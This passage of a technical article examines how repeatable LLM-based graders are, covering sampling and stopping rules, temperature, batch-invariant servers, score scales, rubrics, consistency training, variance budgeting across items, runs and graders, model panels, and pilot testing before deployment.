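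*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models. The tool keeps sampling items whose results are still uncertain and stops sampling the others. Compared with running 200 items ten times each, it used 57% to 97% fewer trials in nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when a model's measured performance is close to zero, because a rare success could then change the conclusion.

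These methods rely on a statistical model to decide when an item is clear, and a bad model can make them stop too soon. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated calls to two graders that scored 100 answers from 1 to 5. The aim was to count the answers that a grader would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. With a flexible statistical model, adaptive sampling was as accurate as equal sampling with 81% to 88% fewer calls. A second statistical model fitted one grader, Gemma-4-31B, badly because the grader's scores for some answers clustered at both ends of the scale. Adaptive sampling concentrated on those answers, and the resulting 90% intervals contained the true count only 13% to 23% of the time, instead of about 90%.

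Users also need to choose the stopping rule and the method of combining grades before they see any results. Zhu and Zhang warn against rerunning a grader until it agrees with an earlier result, or taking a majority vote only after a single run gives a disappointing result. In the pass-mark example, an essay that averages 6.7 passes about 31% of the time on a single run. If someone runs the grader up to three times and stops at the first pass, the essay passes about 67% of the time.

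Even a well-chosen stopping rule saves calls on items where the grader is consistent, whether or not it is right. Lail and Markham tested whether variation in a smaller model's scores could identify the questions it would get wrong, so that those could go to a larger model. Given one question that the smaller model got right and one that it got wrong, the variation identified the wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sending questions to the larger model on this basis was not worth the cost compared with averaging more runs. A rule that stops after three matching verdicts will also stop quickly on an item that the grader gets wrong every time, so human checks should include some items on which the runs agreed.

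## Making a single grade more repeatable

Averaging multiplies the cost of grading, so many developers instead try to make each call more repeatable. They can change how the software picks tokens, the server's arithmetic, the grading task or the model itself. Some of these changes remove influences unrelated to the answer being graded. Others only hide how close a decision was by producing the same grade each time.

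### Temperature zero

The simplest change is to set the temperature to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, this cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining flips may come from position bias, because the study appears to have kept shuffling the order of the answers. That could explain why GPT-4.1-mini still had a 50% flip rate over ten runs on one question.

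In its essay experiment, *LLM Judges as Raters* attributes 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the grader, to sampling at a temperature of 0.7. One grader's scores stopped varying at a temperature of zero, and the cheaper models reached a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00 with a single run. But 62% of the variance remained for the least affected grader, because rounding on the server can still change a grade.

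Greedy decoding may also cost a little accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on SummaC:

| Model | Average sampled run | Standard deviation between sampled runs | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 2.06 | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 0.50 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 0.32 | 79.2% |

They conclude that there is a trade-off between self-consistency and performance. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the three gaps is larger than the standard deviation between sampled runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared two models' scores with those of a human panel at temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and found that temperature had little effect on agreement. On a 0–5 scale, the intraclass correlation with the panel stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 for Llama 3.3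 70B and between 0.78 and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was slightly higher at lower temperatures.

Greedy decoding makes a grade repeatable, but that grade isn't necessarily the one the model would give most often when sampled. Suppose the model is slightly more likely to open its explanation of the borderline essay from earlier with a strength than with a weakness. Greedy decoding always opens with the strength, after which the most probable grade is 8. The essay then gets an 8 every time, although 7 is the most common grade over many sampled runs.

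Identical grades also don't show how close the decision was. A developer can estimate that from the token probabilities, if the service returns them, or by also running the grader a few times at a higher temperature. An exam board could issue the temperature-zero grade but send a person any essay whose sampled grades fall on both sides of the pass mark.

### Removing the effect of other traffic

Batch-invariant computation, which produced Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical answers, is meant to stop other users' traffic from affecting a grade, but it slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the lab's first version and about 34% after the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, improved it. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%, because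 every request had to use the slower routines.

Two systems are designed to avoid that slowdown. *LLM-42* generates tokens with the fast routines, verifies them, and redoes any that fail, so the extra work falls mainly on the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape. Most fast routines give a token the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch keeps the same shape, so padding makes most of the arithmetic repeatable without special routines.

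Caching, like batch size, can cause rounding differences. Many servers store their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that it can alter the output even when requests run one at a time. Graders are probably more exposed to this than most applications because their prompts often open with the same long rubric.

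Turning on a batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee repeatable grades either. Zhu and Zhang's server was running in this mode when disagreement rose 8.4-fold under load. They tested one model on one serving program and one class of GPU, so the failure may be specific to that setup. They advise measuring repeatability under realistic traffic instead of trusting the setting.

Even when the method works, a rounding error can still determine whether a close decision comes out as a 7 or an 8, but the result will be the same every time. Similarly, a grader sampling at temperature 1 on a fully batch-invariant server would repeat its grade exactly if the seed were fixed, but a different seed might produce a different grade. Changing the software can also affect results. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the program running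 the model changed.

Batch-invariant computation keeps server load from affecting a student's mark, which would be unfair. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against removing variation from model outputs at all. For grading, that objection matters mainly when someone measures the variation, because a student graded in a single run gains nothing from the other grades the model might have given.

### The number of score levels

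Using fewer score levels makes identical grades more likely, even if the grader's judgment stays the same. The borderline essay gets a 7 in 50% of runs, an 8 in 35% and a 6 in 15%, so two runs agree about 40% of the time. Merging the ten grades into five bands raises agreement to about 75% if 7 and 8 share a band, but only to about 55% if 6 and 7 do. Merging also loses information. If 7 and 8 share a band, the grade no longer distinguishes an essay that deserves a 7 from one that deserves an 8.

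*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) was an early test of how the scale affects repeatability. Five models scored texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, returning only a score. The test used 1,000 examples per criterion and five runs at temperature 1. The four scales were 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five verbal levels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes/no. Every model except Mistral-Instruct was less self-consistent on the verbal and yes/no scales than on the numerical ones.

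That result may be partly due to the statistic. Lee and colleagues measured self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which depends on the type of scale. In the six-essay example, the same 24 grades had an alpha of 0.87 as scores and 0.68 as passes and fails. A yes/no grader could therefore have a lower alpha without being more erratic.

Lee and colleagues also measured inter-scale consistency, which is how well a model's scores on one scale match its scores on another. The two numerical scales matched each other better than the 1–5 scale matched the verbal one, and yes/no verdicts matched the 1–10 scores poorly. Grades given before and after a change of scale may therefore not be comparable.

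That study used small, old models and compared their scores with GPT-4's instead of people's. Li and colleagues had six newer models and a panel of twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. All of them could give fractional scores, so any difference between the scales came from their range, not from the number of grades available.

| Scale | Intraclass correlation between the average model score and the average human score | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
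|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–10 scale did worst on five of the six benchmarks and for five of the six models, but it did best on MT-Bench. The difference between the 0–5 and 0–100 scales is too small to justify preferring either one in general, especially with only 25 items per benchmark.

The inter-scale results in the same study are harder to interpret. The average intraclass correlation across the three scales was 0.95 on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and 0.74 on MT-Bench. Li and colleagues treat the shortfall from perfect agreement as an effect of the scale, but the models ran at temperature 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even on an unchanged scale. Separating the two effects would require repeated runs on each scale.

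Researchers sometimes choose a grading scale by how often different graders agree when using it. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, adopted a five-point scale because three models agreed most often on it. They gave the same score only 40% of the time, and the comparison doesn't show how often each model would repeat its own score.

### Clearer criteria and reference answers

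A grader can interpret a vague criterion differently in each run. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, replacing a bare criterion name with a phrase, and then with a paragraph, generally raised self-consistency, though the pattern was uneven. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had graders write their own rubric first. This reduced inconsistency on individual pairs of answers by 16.1% and inconsistency across whole sets of answers by 11.0%, a larger improvement than deeper reasoning produced.

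Neither result shows that the clearer criteria were the right ones. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment on summaries, health advice and dialogue. Clarifying the rubrics without using human labels increased five graders' agreement with one another but not with people. The experiment measured agreement between models, not between repeat runs, but the same thing could happen with one grader. A clarification can settle an ambiguity in a way that human raters wouldn't accept, and the grader will apply that reading every time.

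Describing what each score level means has the same limitation. The two consistent but inaccurate graders in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* were given descriptions of five bands of the 0–100 scale, along with five explicit criteria. The study didn't test a prompt without the descriptions, so it can't show whether they helped.

Checklists replace one broad judgment with several narrow ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared yes/no criteria with three-level criteria that allowed partial credit. Agreement with human graders, measured by an accuracy score called macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no and 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the gap, however, arises because two options are easier to match by chance than three. With evenly split labels, random guessing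 would score 0.50 on two options and 0.33 on three. After a rough correction for guessing, yes/no criteria still score higher, at about 0.48 against 0.33, but the gap is smaller.

Limited evidence from medical training supports the same conclusion. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human raters' scores on practice consultations. For checklist-style scoring of 67 dialogues, the intraclass correlation was 0.41, and it rose to 0.85 when the researchers kept only patient consultations that involved no documents. GPT-4o-mini did worse on naturalness and fluency, but the human raters barely agreed with one another on these, so no grader could have matched them well.

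A checklist does make persistent errors easier to locate. The errors Zhu found were concentrated in a few checklist items, which a developer could rewrite. A single overall score would not have shown where the errors were.

Reference answers reduce another source of variation, because without one a grader may have to work out the correct answer itself and may do so differently in each run. Li and colleagues found that models agreed least with people on benchmarks where, in their view, a response is hard to score without more context or reference information. They didn't test adding references, so this is only indirect support. If a reference answer omits a valid approach, the grader may mark that approach down in every run, when it might have accepted it in some runs without the reference.

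### A separate call for each criterion

When a grader scores several criteria in one call, it writes each score after the earlier ones, so random variation early in the output can affect every score that follows. Suppose an essay's total is the sum of five scores, each with noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The total's standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2 points, if the noise is uncorrelated across scores, but √(5 + 20 × 0.3), or about 3.3 points, if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Scoring each criterion in a separate call should bring the total's standard deviation closer to 2.2.

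*LLM Judges as Raters* tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo, a tendency in all kinds of raters to let a general impression of an essay affect their scores for distinct qualities. The study estimated halo as the correlation left between a grader's five scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the grader's severity. Separate calls reduced the median for six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of the six. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the main study and describes it as exploratory. It doesn't show how much of the halo varied from run to run, so any effect of separate calls on the repeatability of totals remains a prediction.

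Splitting the criteria within a single call takes less computation. In *CodEv*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded student programs with a prompt that required reasons and separate scores for correctness (out of 80), readability (10) and functionality (10). With small models, their system came much closer to teaching assistants' marks than a plain prompt did, but it made little difference with large models. The system also took the most frequent of ten scores, so the prompt may not account for all of the improvement. The two small models were still off by an average of 17 and 21 points out of 100, compared with about 6 for the large ones.

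### Training graders to be consistent

Developers can also train a grader to vary less. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model produce several outputs for the same item, gives each a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *FairJudge* ends its training with GRPO and rewards judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings, such as pointwise and pairwise grading. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, most specialized training of graders improves their consistency.

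A reward for agreement alone can make a grader worse. Suppose it is right about a pass/fail item in a share *p* of runs. Two runs agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The chance that two gradings of the same answer agree is lowest when the grader is equally likely to pass or fail it, and rises to 1 when the grader always gives the same verdict. Training a grader to maximize this agreement pushes it toward whichever verdict it already favors. A grader that is right about an answer 80% of the time moves toward always being right about it, while one that is right 40% of the time moves toward always being wrong. A grader that passes every answer would earn the maximum reward from the start.

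*J1* (2025) instead rewards consistency only when the verdicts are correct. Its consistency reward is 1 if the grader picks the better of two answers in both orders, and 0 otherwise. A grader that always chooses the first answer is right in only one of the two orders, so its reward is 0. If the grader has the same chance *p* of being right in each order, and the two runs are independent, its expected reward is *p*². This increases with *p* all the way from 0 to 1, so training favors the correct verdict even on items the grader usually gets wrong.

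Under this rule, a grader can still earn more by making stable errors than random ones. A grader that has an 80% chance of being right in each run on every pair earns 0.64 on average. One that is always right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest earns 0.80 with the same accuracy. A majority vote could correct most of the first grader's mistakes but none of the second's. The grader also learns from the rule's labels, so if the people who supplied them tended to prefer longer answers, it will learn to prefer longer answers in both orders.

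*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) guards against this by using agreement with people as its main test. It infers the reasoning behind ratings, uses that reasoning to train graders and refine written guidelines, and checks the results on items held out from training. It also measures reliability across graders, as a secondary criterion.

A developer who trains a grader for consistency can run a similar check on the items that the original grader graded correctly in less than half of its runs. If the original was right 40% of the time on those items and the trained version is never right, training has improved self-consistency by eliminating the correct grades.

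## Dividing a budget among items, repetitions and graders

A developer with a budget of 600 grading calls could grade 600 answers once each, grade 100 answers six times each, or split the calls among several graders. The best choice depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the score of one answer or the average score of many.

### New items or more runs

Suppose the questions in a benchmark are a random sample of some kind of task, and the developer wants a chatbot's average score on that kind of task. The answers differ in their long-run scores (item variance), and each score also varies from run to run (run variance). With *n* items and *k* runs of each, the variance of the benchmark's average is

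item variance ÷ *n* + run variance ÷ (*nk*)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for a model that answers each question several times, but it also holds for a grader that scores each answer several times. Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second. With a fixed number of calls, *nk* is constant, so the total is lowest with as many items as possible and one run of each.

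In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, about 55% of the variance in scores was between questions and 45% was between runs, which gives an item variance of 0.444 and a run variance of 0.359 on the ten-point scale.

| Items | Runs per item | Total calls | Standard error of the average | Standard error of one answer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.090 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 0.071 | 0.24 |
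| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.053 | 0.35 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.037 | 0.60 |

Even unlimited runs of the same 100 items would leave a standard error of 0.067 in the average. The advice is the opposite for a single student's grade (last column). Marking 500 more essays by other people doesn't make that grade more precise, so the only way to improve it is to mark the student's own essay repeatedly.

New items may cost much more than grading calls, because someone has to write the question and the chatbot has to answer it. Minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of runs per item:

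*k* = √((cost of an item ÷ cost of a call) × (run variance ÷ item variance))

With the variances above, one run per item is best if an item costs the same as a call, and four runs are best if an item costs 20 times as much.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make an average more precise. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A single sampled answer per question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from sampling. At temperature zero, each question's score becomes a fixed 0 or 1. The sampling variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, so the total is the same and more runs cannot reduce it. Averaging four sampled answers per question at the original temperature would reduce it to 1/8.

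Repetition matters more when a developer compares two models on the same questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes the variation in difficulty that affects both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when the noise between runs is larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In the example above, run noise makes up 45% of the variance of one model's average. If two models have the same variances and their long-run scores on the questions correlate at 0.9, run noise makes up 89% of the variance of the difference between them. A developer who has no more questions to add can then gain a lot from more runs.

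### Does a 13.6% flip rate reverse rankings?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* converts its average flip rate into a "noise budget". By this estimate, a grader that judges each of 100 questions once will produce 13.6 incorrect outcomes on average. Yagubyan argues that this many errors could plausibly reverse the order of neighboring models whose scores are up to 10 points apart.

If a grader's flip rate averages 13.6% over 100 questions, the expected number of verdicts that differ from its usual ones is 13.6. The win rate moves by much less, because some flips help one model and some help the other. If every verdict is a win or a loss and the runs are independent, a question with flip rate *f* adds *f*(1 − *f*) to the variance of the number of wins. With a flip rate of 13.6% on every question, the variance is 100 × 0.136 × 0.864, or about 11.8, and the standard deviation is about 3.4 wins. This is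 the largest standard deviation possible for that average, because uneven flip rates give a smaller variance.

Suppose the grader compares each of two models with the same baseline model on these 100 questions. The difference between their win rates has a standard deviation of at most 4.9 points. A single run puts the two models in the wrong order about 2% of the time if their long-run win rates are 10 points apart, about 15% if they are 5 points apart and about 34% if they are 2 points apart. Yagubyan's warning is therefore reasonable for models with similar win rates but too strong for models 10 points apart.

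The choice of questions contributes at least as much error as the variation between runs. For a win rate near 50% on 100 questions graded once each, the two sources together give a standard error of 5 points. Removing all the run noise would lower it to 3.6 points at best, while grading another 100 questions once each would lower it to 3.5.

Flips also have an effect that doesn't cancel. Suppose a model wins a share *w* of questions according to the grader's usual verdicts, and every verdict has the same chance *f* of flipping. The expected win rate is then

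50% + (*w* − 50%) × (1 − 2*f*)

At a flip rate of 13.6%, a true win rate of 70% is measured as 64.6%, and one of 60% as 57.3%. Adding questions doesn't correct this error, but taking a majority vote over several runs reduces it. If the flip rate is the same for every model, their ranking stays the same. If it differs, the ranking can change. A model with a true win rate of 70% and a flip rate of 25% would score 60%, below the 63.5% of a model with a true win rate of 65% and a flip rate of 5%.

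This is a distortion only if the usual verdict is the right thing to measure. If a grader splits 55 to 45 on a question, a developer could reasonably treat the result as nearly a tie, and the expected win rate would then be the better summary.

Yagubyan's definition of the noise budget also covers a change of grader, which the figure of 13.6 does not include. Rerunning one grader with the same prompt does not show how verdicts vary between graders or between prompt wordings. The two graders' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. In a smaller test, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

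### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much sources such as items, graders and runs each contribute to the variation in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that researchers first make these estimates in a pilot, then use them to predict how reliable other combinations of items, graders and runs would be.

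*LLM Judges as Raters* has unusually good data for this because all 12 graders scored every Portuguese essay three times. The variances below are for scores out of 1,000.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Graders (differences in severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
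| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

"Grader by essay" is the variation that remains when graders disagree about particular essays after allowing for each grader's severity. Estimating it separately from run noise requires repeated runs. If each grader had scored each essay only once, the 3,471 and the 1,877 would have merged into a single figure, and nobody could have calculated whether extra runs or extra graders would help more.

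For decisions that depend on the score itself, such as passing or failing, all the grader differences count as error. The coefficient for such decisions is called dependability. With *m* randomly chosen graders and *k* runs of each, it is

essay variance ÷ (essay variance + all grader variance ÷ *m* + run variance ÷ (*mk*))

where the essay variance is 14,552 and all grader variance is 4,048 + 245 + 3,471, or 7,764. For ranking essays, severity drops out as long as the same graders mark every essay.

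| Calls for each essay | Dependability of the score | Reliability of the ranking | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one run | 0.60 | 0.72 | 98 |
| One grader, three runs | 0.63 | 0.77 | 92 |
| One grader, unlimited runs | 0.65 | 0.80 | 88 |
| Three graders, one run each | 0.82 | 0.89 | 57 |
| Three graders, three runs each | 0.84 | 0.91 | 53 |

Calling three different graders once each is far better than calling one grader any number of times. Averaging scores from different graders partly cancels their differences in severity, their differences in how they score particular essays, and run noise. Averaging repeated runs of one grader reduces only the run noise.

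The figures for one run of one grader, 0.60 and 0.72, are lower than in Sunkavalli's own analysis, where most of the same graders reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single run. His coefficient measures how well a grader reproduces its own scores, so it leaves out differences between graders. It is the right measure for an exam board that has chosen a grader and wants to know whether a second run would give the same marks. The lower figures apply when the board could as easily have chosen another model, or when different models mark different students.

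Dependability measures agreement with the average score that all such graders would give, which may not be the right score. If every grader overrates the same essay, that error counts as essay variance and makes the scores look more dependable. Running all 12 graders once would give a dependability of about 0.95, but their average would still be 88 points below the human scores.

A larger panel wouldn't agree much better with people about which essays were best either. The individual graders' correlations with the human scores averaged about 0.52. Averaging all 36 scores for each essay should raise the correlation only to about 0.58, according to the attenuation formula, if the graders' individual quirks are unrelated to the human scores.

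### Confidence intervals that ignore the grader

Benchmark reports often give a confidence interval based on one grader and one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that such intervals become more misleading as the benchmark grows. Adding items reduces the variance from the choice of items but not the variance from the choice of grader and prompt. The interval therefore narrows around the average that this one grader and prompt would give, even if other reasonable choices would give a different average.

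Messing tested this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Three graders judged each match under five wordings of the prompt. He checked how often a 95% interval from one grader and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. These intervals contained it reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that allowed for the choice of grader and prompt contained that average at least 95% of the time.

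The target in that test was the graders' own average, so the result doesn't show which intervals were closer to human opinion. In a separate test, averaging over all the graders and prompts raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders scored each answer on its own, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

The best use of extra calls varied between benchmarks. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and graders' disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Run noise accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many calls as one grader and one prompt. Using the three graders with five prompts and eight runs of each combination would take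 120 times as many calls and reduce the error by only a further 5%. Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders differ, but the pattern persisted when Messing left out each one in turn.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader because it has an answer key, the choice of questions caused about 80% of the variance. Making three calls on every question produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as dividing the calls according to a pilot. The pilot-based plan was to add questions first and reword the prompt only after using all 200.

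Some published intervals are narrower still because they account only for variation between reruns of the same items. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 computing tasks, uses such intervals, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

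The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* measured several of these sources of error. Its rerun intervals were about as wide as the gaps between neighboring models, which is roughly the width that the reported variation between runs implies for one pass over the 200 test items. Averaging ten passes should make the intervals about a third as wide, so repetition could remove most of this error.

Repetition can't do the same for the other two sources. Intervals that allowed for the choice of items had median widths of 0.015 to 0.037, depending on the task. Of the 38 pairs of neighboring models, these intervals separated seven on summarization, two on question answering and one on topic extraction. (Paired comparisons might separate more, because every model faced the same items.)

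*MÖVE* also had three graders score the same answers. The standard deviation between graders was two to four times that between runs of one grader, so the variance was roughly 5 to 17 times as large. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. GPT-4o mini marked answers down unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. The graders also ranked the answers differently, with average rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68. The benchmark still uses GPT-4o mini alone, partly to save money, and *MÖVE* advises treating the rankings as broad tiers.

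### What a panel of models adds

If graders' mistakes were independent, a panel would soon become very accurate. In practice, different models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their errors is as variable as that of a smaller number of independent graders:

effective number of graders = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, this approaches 1 ÷ *r*, so correlated errors limit even an unlimited panel.

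Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar graders could not raise this above about 2.6. The first five graders provided 90% of the panel's effective votes.

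| Task | Majority of nine graders | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs from MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI when their votes were combined. Weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy, or estimating each grader's error rates with a statistical model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that figure. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items.

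Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed, and models that all choose the same minority reading are all marked wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was also only 2.0 on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers. Kohli also identified the best single grader from the same results used for the comparison, which slightly favors that grader, but this effect is too small to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI.

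In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when four graders predicted whether programs would pass the tests in a coding contest. They measured the chance that a grader gives a passing program a higher score than a failing one. Combining the four graders raised this chance about seven percentage points above the average for a single grader, but the best grader alone did better than the combination. A panel is therefore a reasonable precaution when it isn't clear which grader is best, but otherwise the best grader alone can be a better choice.

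The mistakes of newer, more accurate models aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Panel | Effective number on RewardBench | Majority accuracy on RewardBench | Majority accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
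| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across all six frontier models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel had the highest effective number. But the small models were less accurate, and on RewardBench the mixed panel did slightly worse than the three frontier models alone. The effective number isn't enough for choosing a panel, because it measures how much the graders' errors overlap and not how accurate the graders are.

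Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look statistically significant when it isn't. If ten graders judge the same 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes, but these aren't 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such sets of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%. In 28% of the sets, only the first test found a significant difference. That share was at most 2% in the math and precise-instruction categories, so the risk depends heavily on the task. Treating repeated runs of one grader as independent observations is the same mistake.

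*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the variance-based approach of *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* from one grader to several that differ in cost. The best grader for each item is the one with the lowest product of cost per call and score variance. Suppose one grader costs 1 cent a call and its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, while another costs 5 cents and has a standard deviation of half a point. The products are 1 and 1.25, so five calls to the cheaper grader give a more precise average than one call to the other. To minimize the largest error on any item, each item should get a share of the budget proportional to its lowest product. The rule ignores bias, so it would favor a cheap grader that gives nearly the same wrong score every time.

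## Testing a grader before use and monitoring it afterwards

Consistency and severity depend so much on the model, the prompt and the task that a published figure can't show how a particular grader will behave. An exam board or developer has to test the grader on its own material, correct what it can, and keep checking, because the model behind a commercial service can change.

### Pilot, simulate, then set the threshold

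Zhu and Zhang set their 99% standard for repeated rankings before measuring how often rankings matched, so they didn't know the grader had almost no chance of passing. They had made 52,988 requests by the end of that work. A pilot of about 1,000 calls would have revealed the problem, and cost roughly 3 yuan when they eventually ran one. They now recommend running a pilot and then simulating the test before setting the threshold.

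A pilot test should use the same prompt, settings and service as the real grading, and similar items, including borderline ones. It should measure how much each item's grade varies between runs and how far apart different items' grades are, because the same variation matters more when grades are close. For rankings, Zhu and Zhang advise using the pilot to set a minimum gap between grades, excluding pairs that fall below it, and reporting how many pairs were excluded.

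The pilot should also check that the service applies the settings. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a provider handled a setting differently from its documentation. In one, the output was 39 times the supposed maximum length. Another provider rejected a temperature of zero.

Items with known errors show whether the grader can detect the differences that matter. Zhu and Zhang had a model rank one correct solution to an arithmetic problem against nine with deliberate errors. The model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 76% of comparisons when the error changed the result by less than 0.1%, and in 99% when the change was between 10% and 100%. But the kind of error mattered more than its size. For the largest off-by-one errors, the model ranked the correct solution higher only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although this figure is based on just 36 comparisons.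 A pilot for an essay grader should therefore include each kind of error that the rubric penalizes, not just a range of good and bad essays.

The simulation then shows how often a good grader would pass the proposed test and how often a bad one would. Zhu and Zhang suggest that a good one should pass at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%. Suppose the test regrades 100 items once and counts how many grades match. If items change independently, the chances of passing are:

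| Grader's true match rate | Passes if 99 must match | Passes if 97 must match |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 74% | 98% |
| 95% | 4% | 26% |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 0.8% |

A developer who would accept a match rate of 99% but not 90% should require 97 matches out of 100, because requiring 99 would reject a 99% grader about a quarter of the time. If 95% is also unacceptable, neither threshold works and the test needs more items. With 300 items and up to six changed grades allowed, a 99% grader passes about 97% of the time and a 95% grader passes less than 1% of the time.

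The developer should fix the threshold and the statistic before the real test, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

### A five-step protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks for any grader before deployment:

1. Report chance-corrected agreement with human labels as the main figure, since raw agreement can look high when one label is common.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders, to measure position bias.
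3. Run the grader at least three times at temperature zero with caching off, to measure self-consistency.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If self-consistency is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the grader reliable.

The fourth step is included because a grader that does well on one kind of task may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

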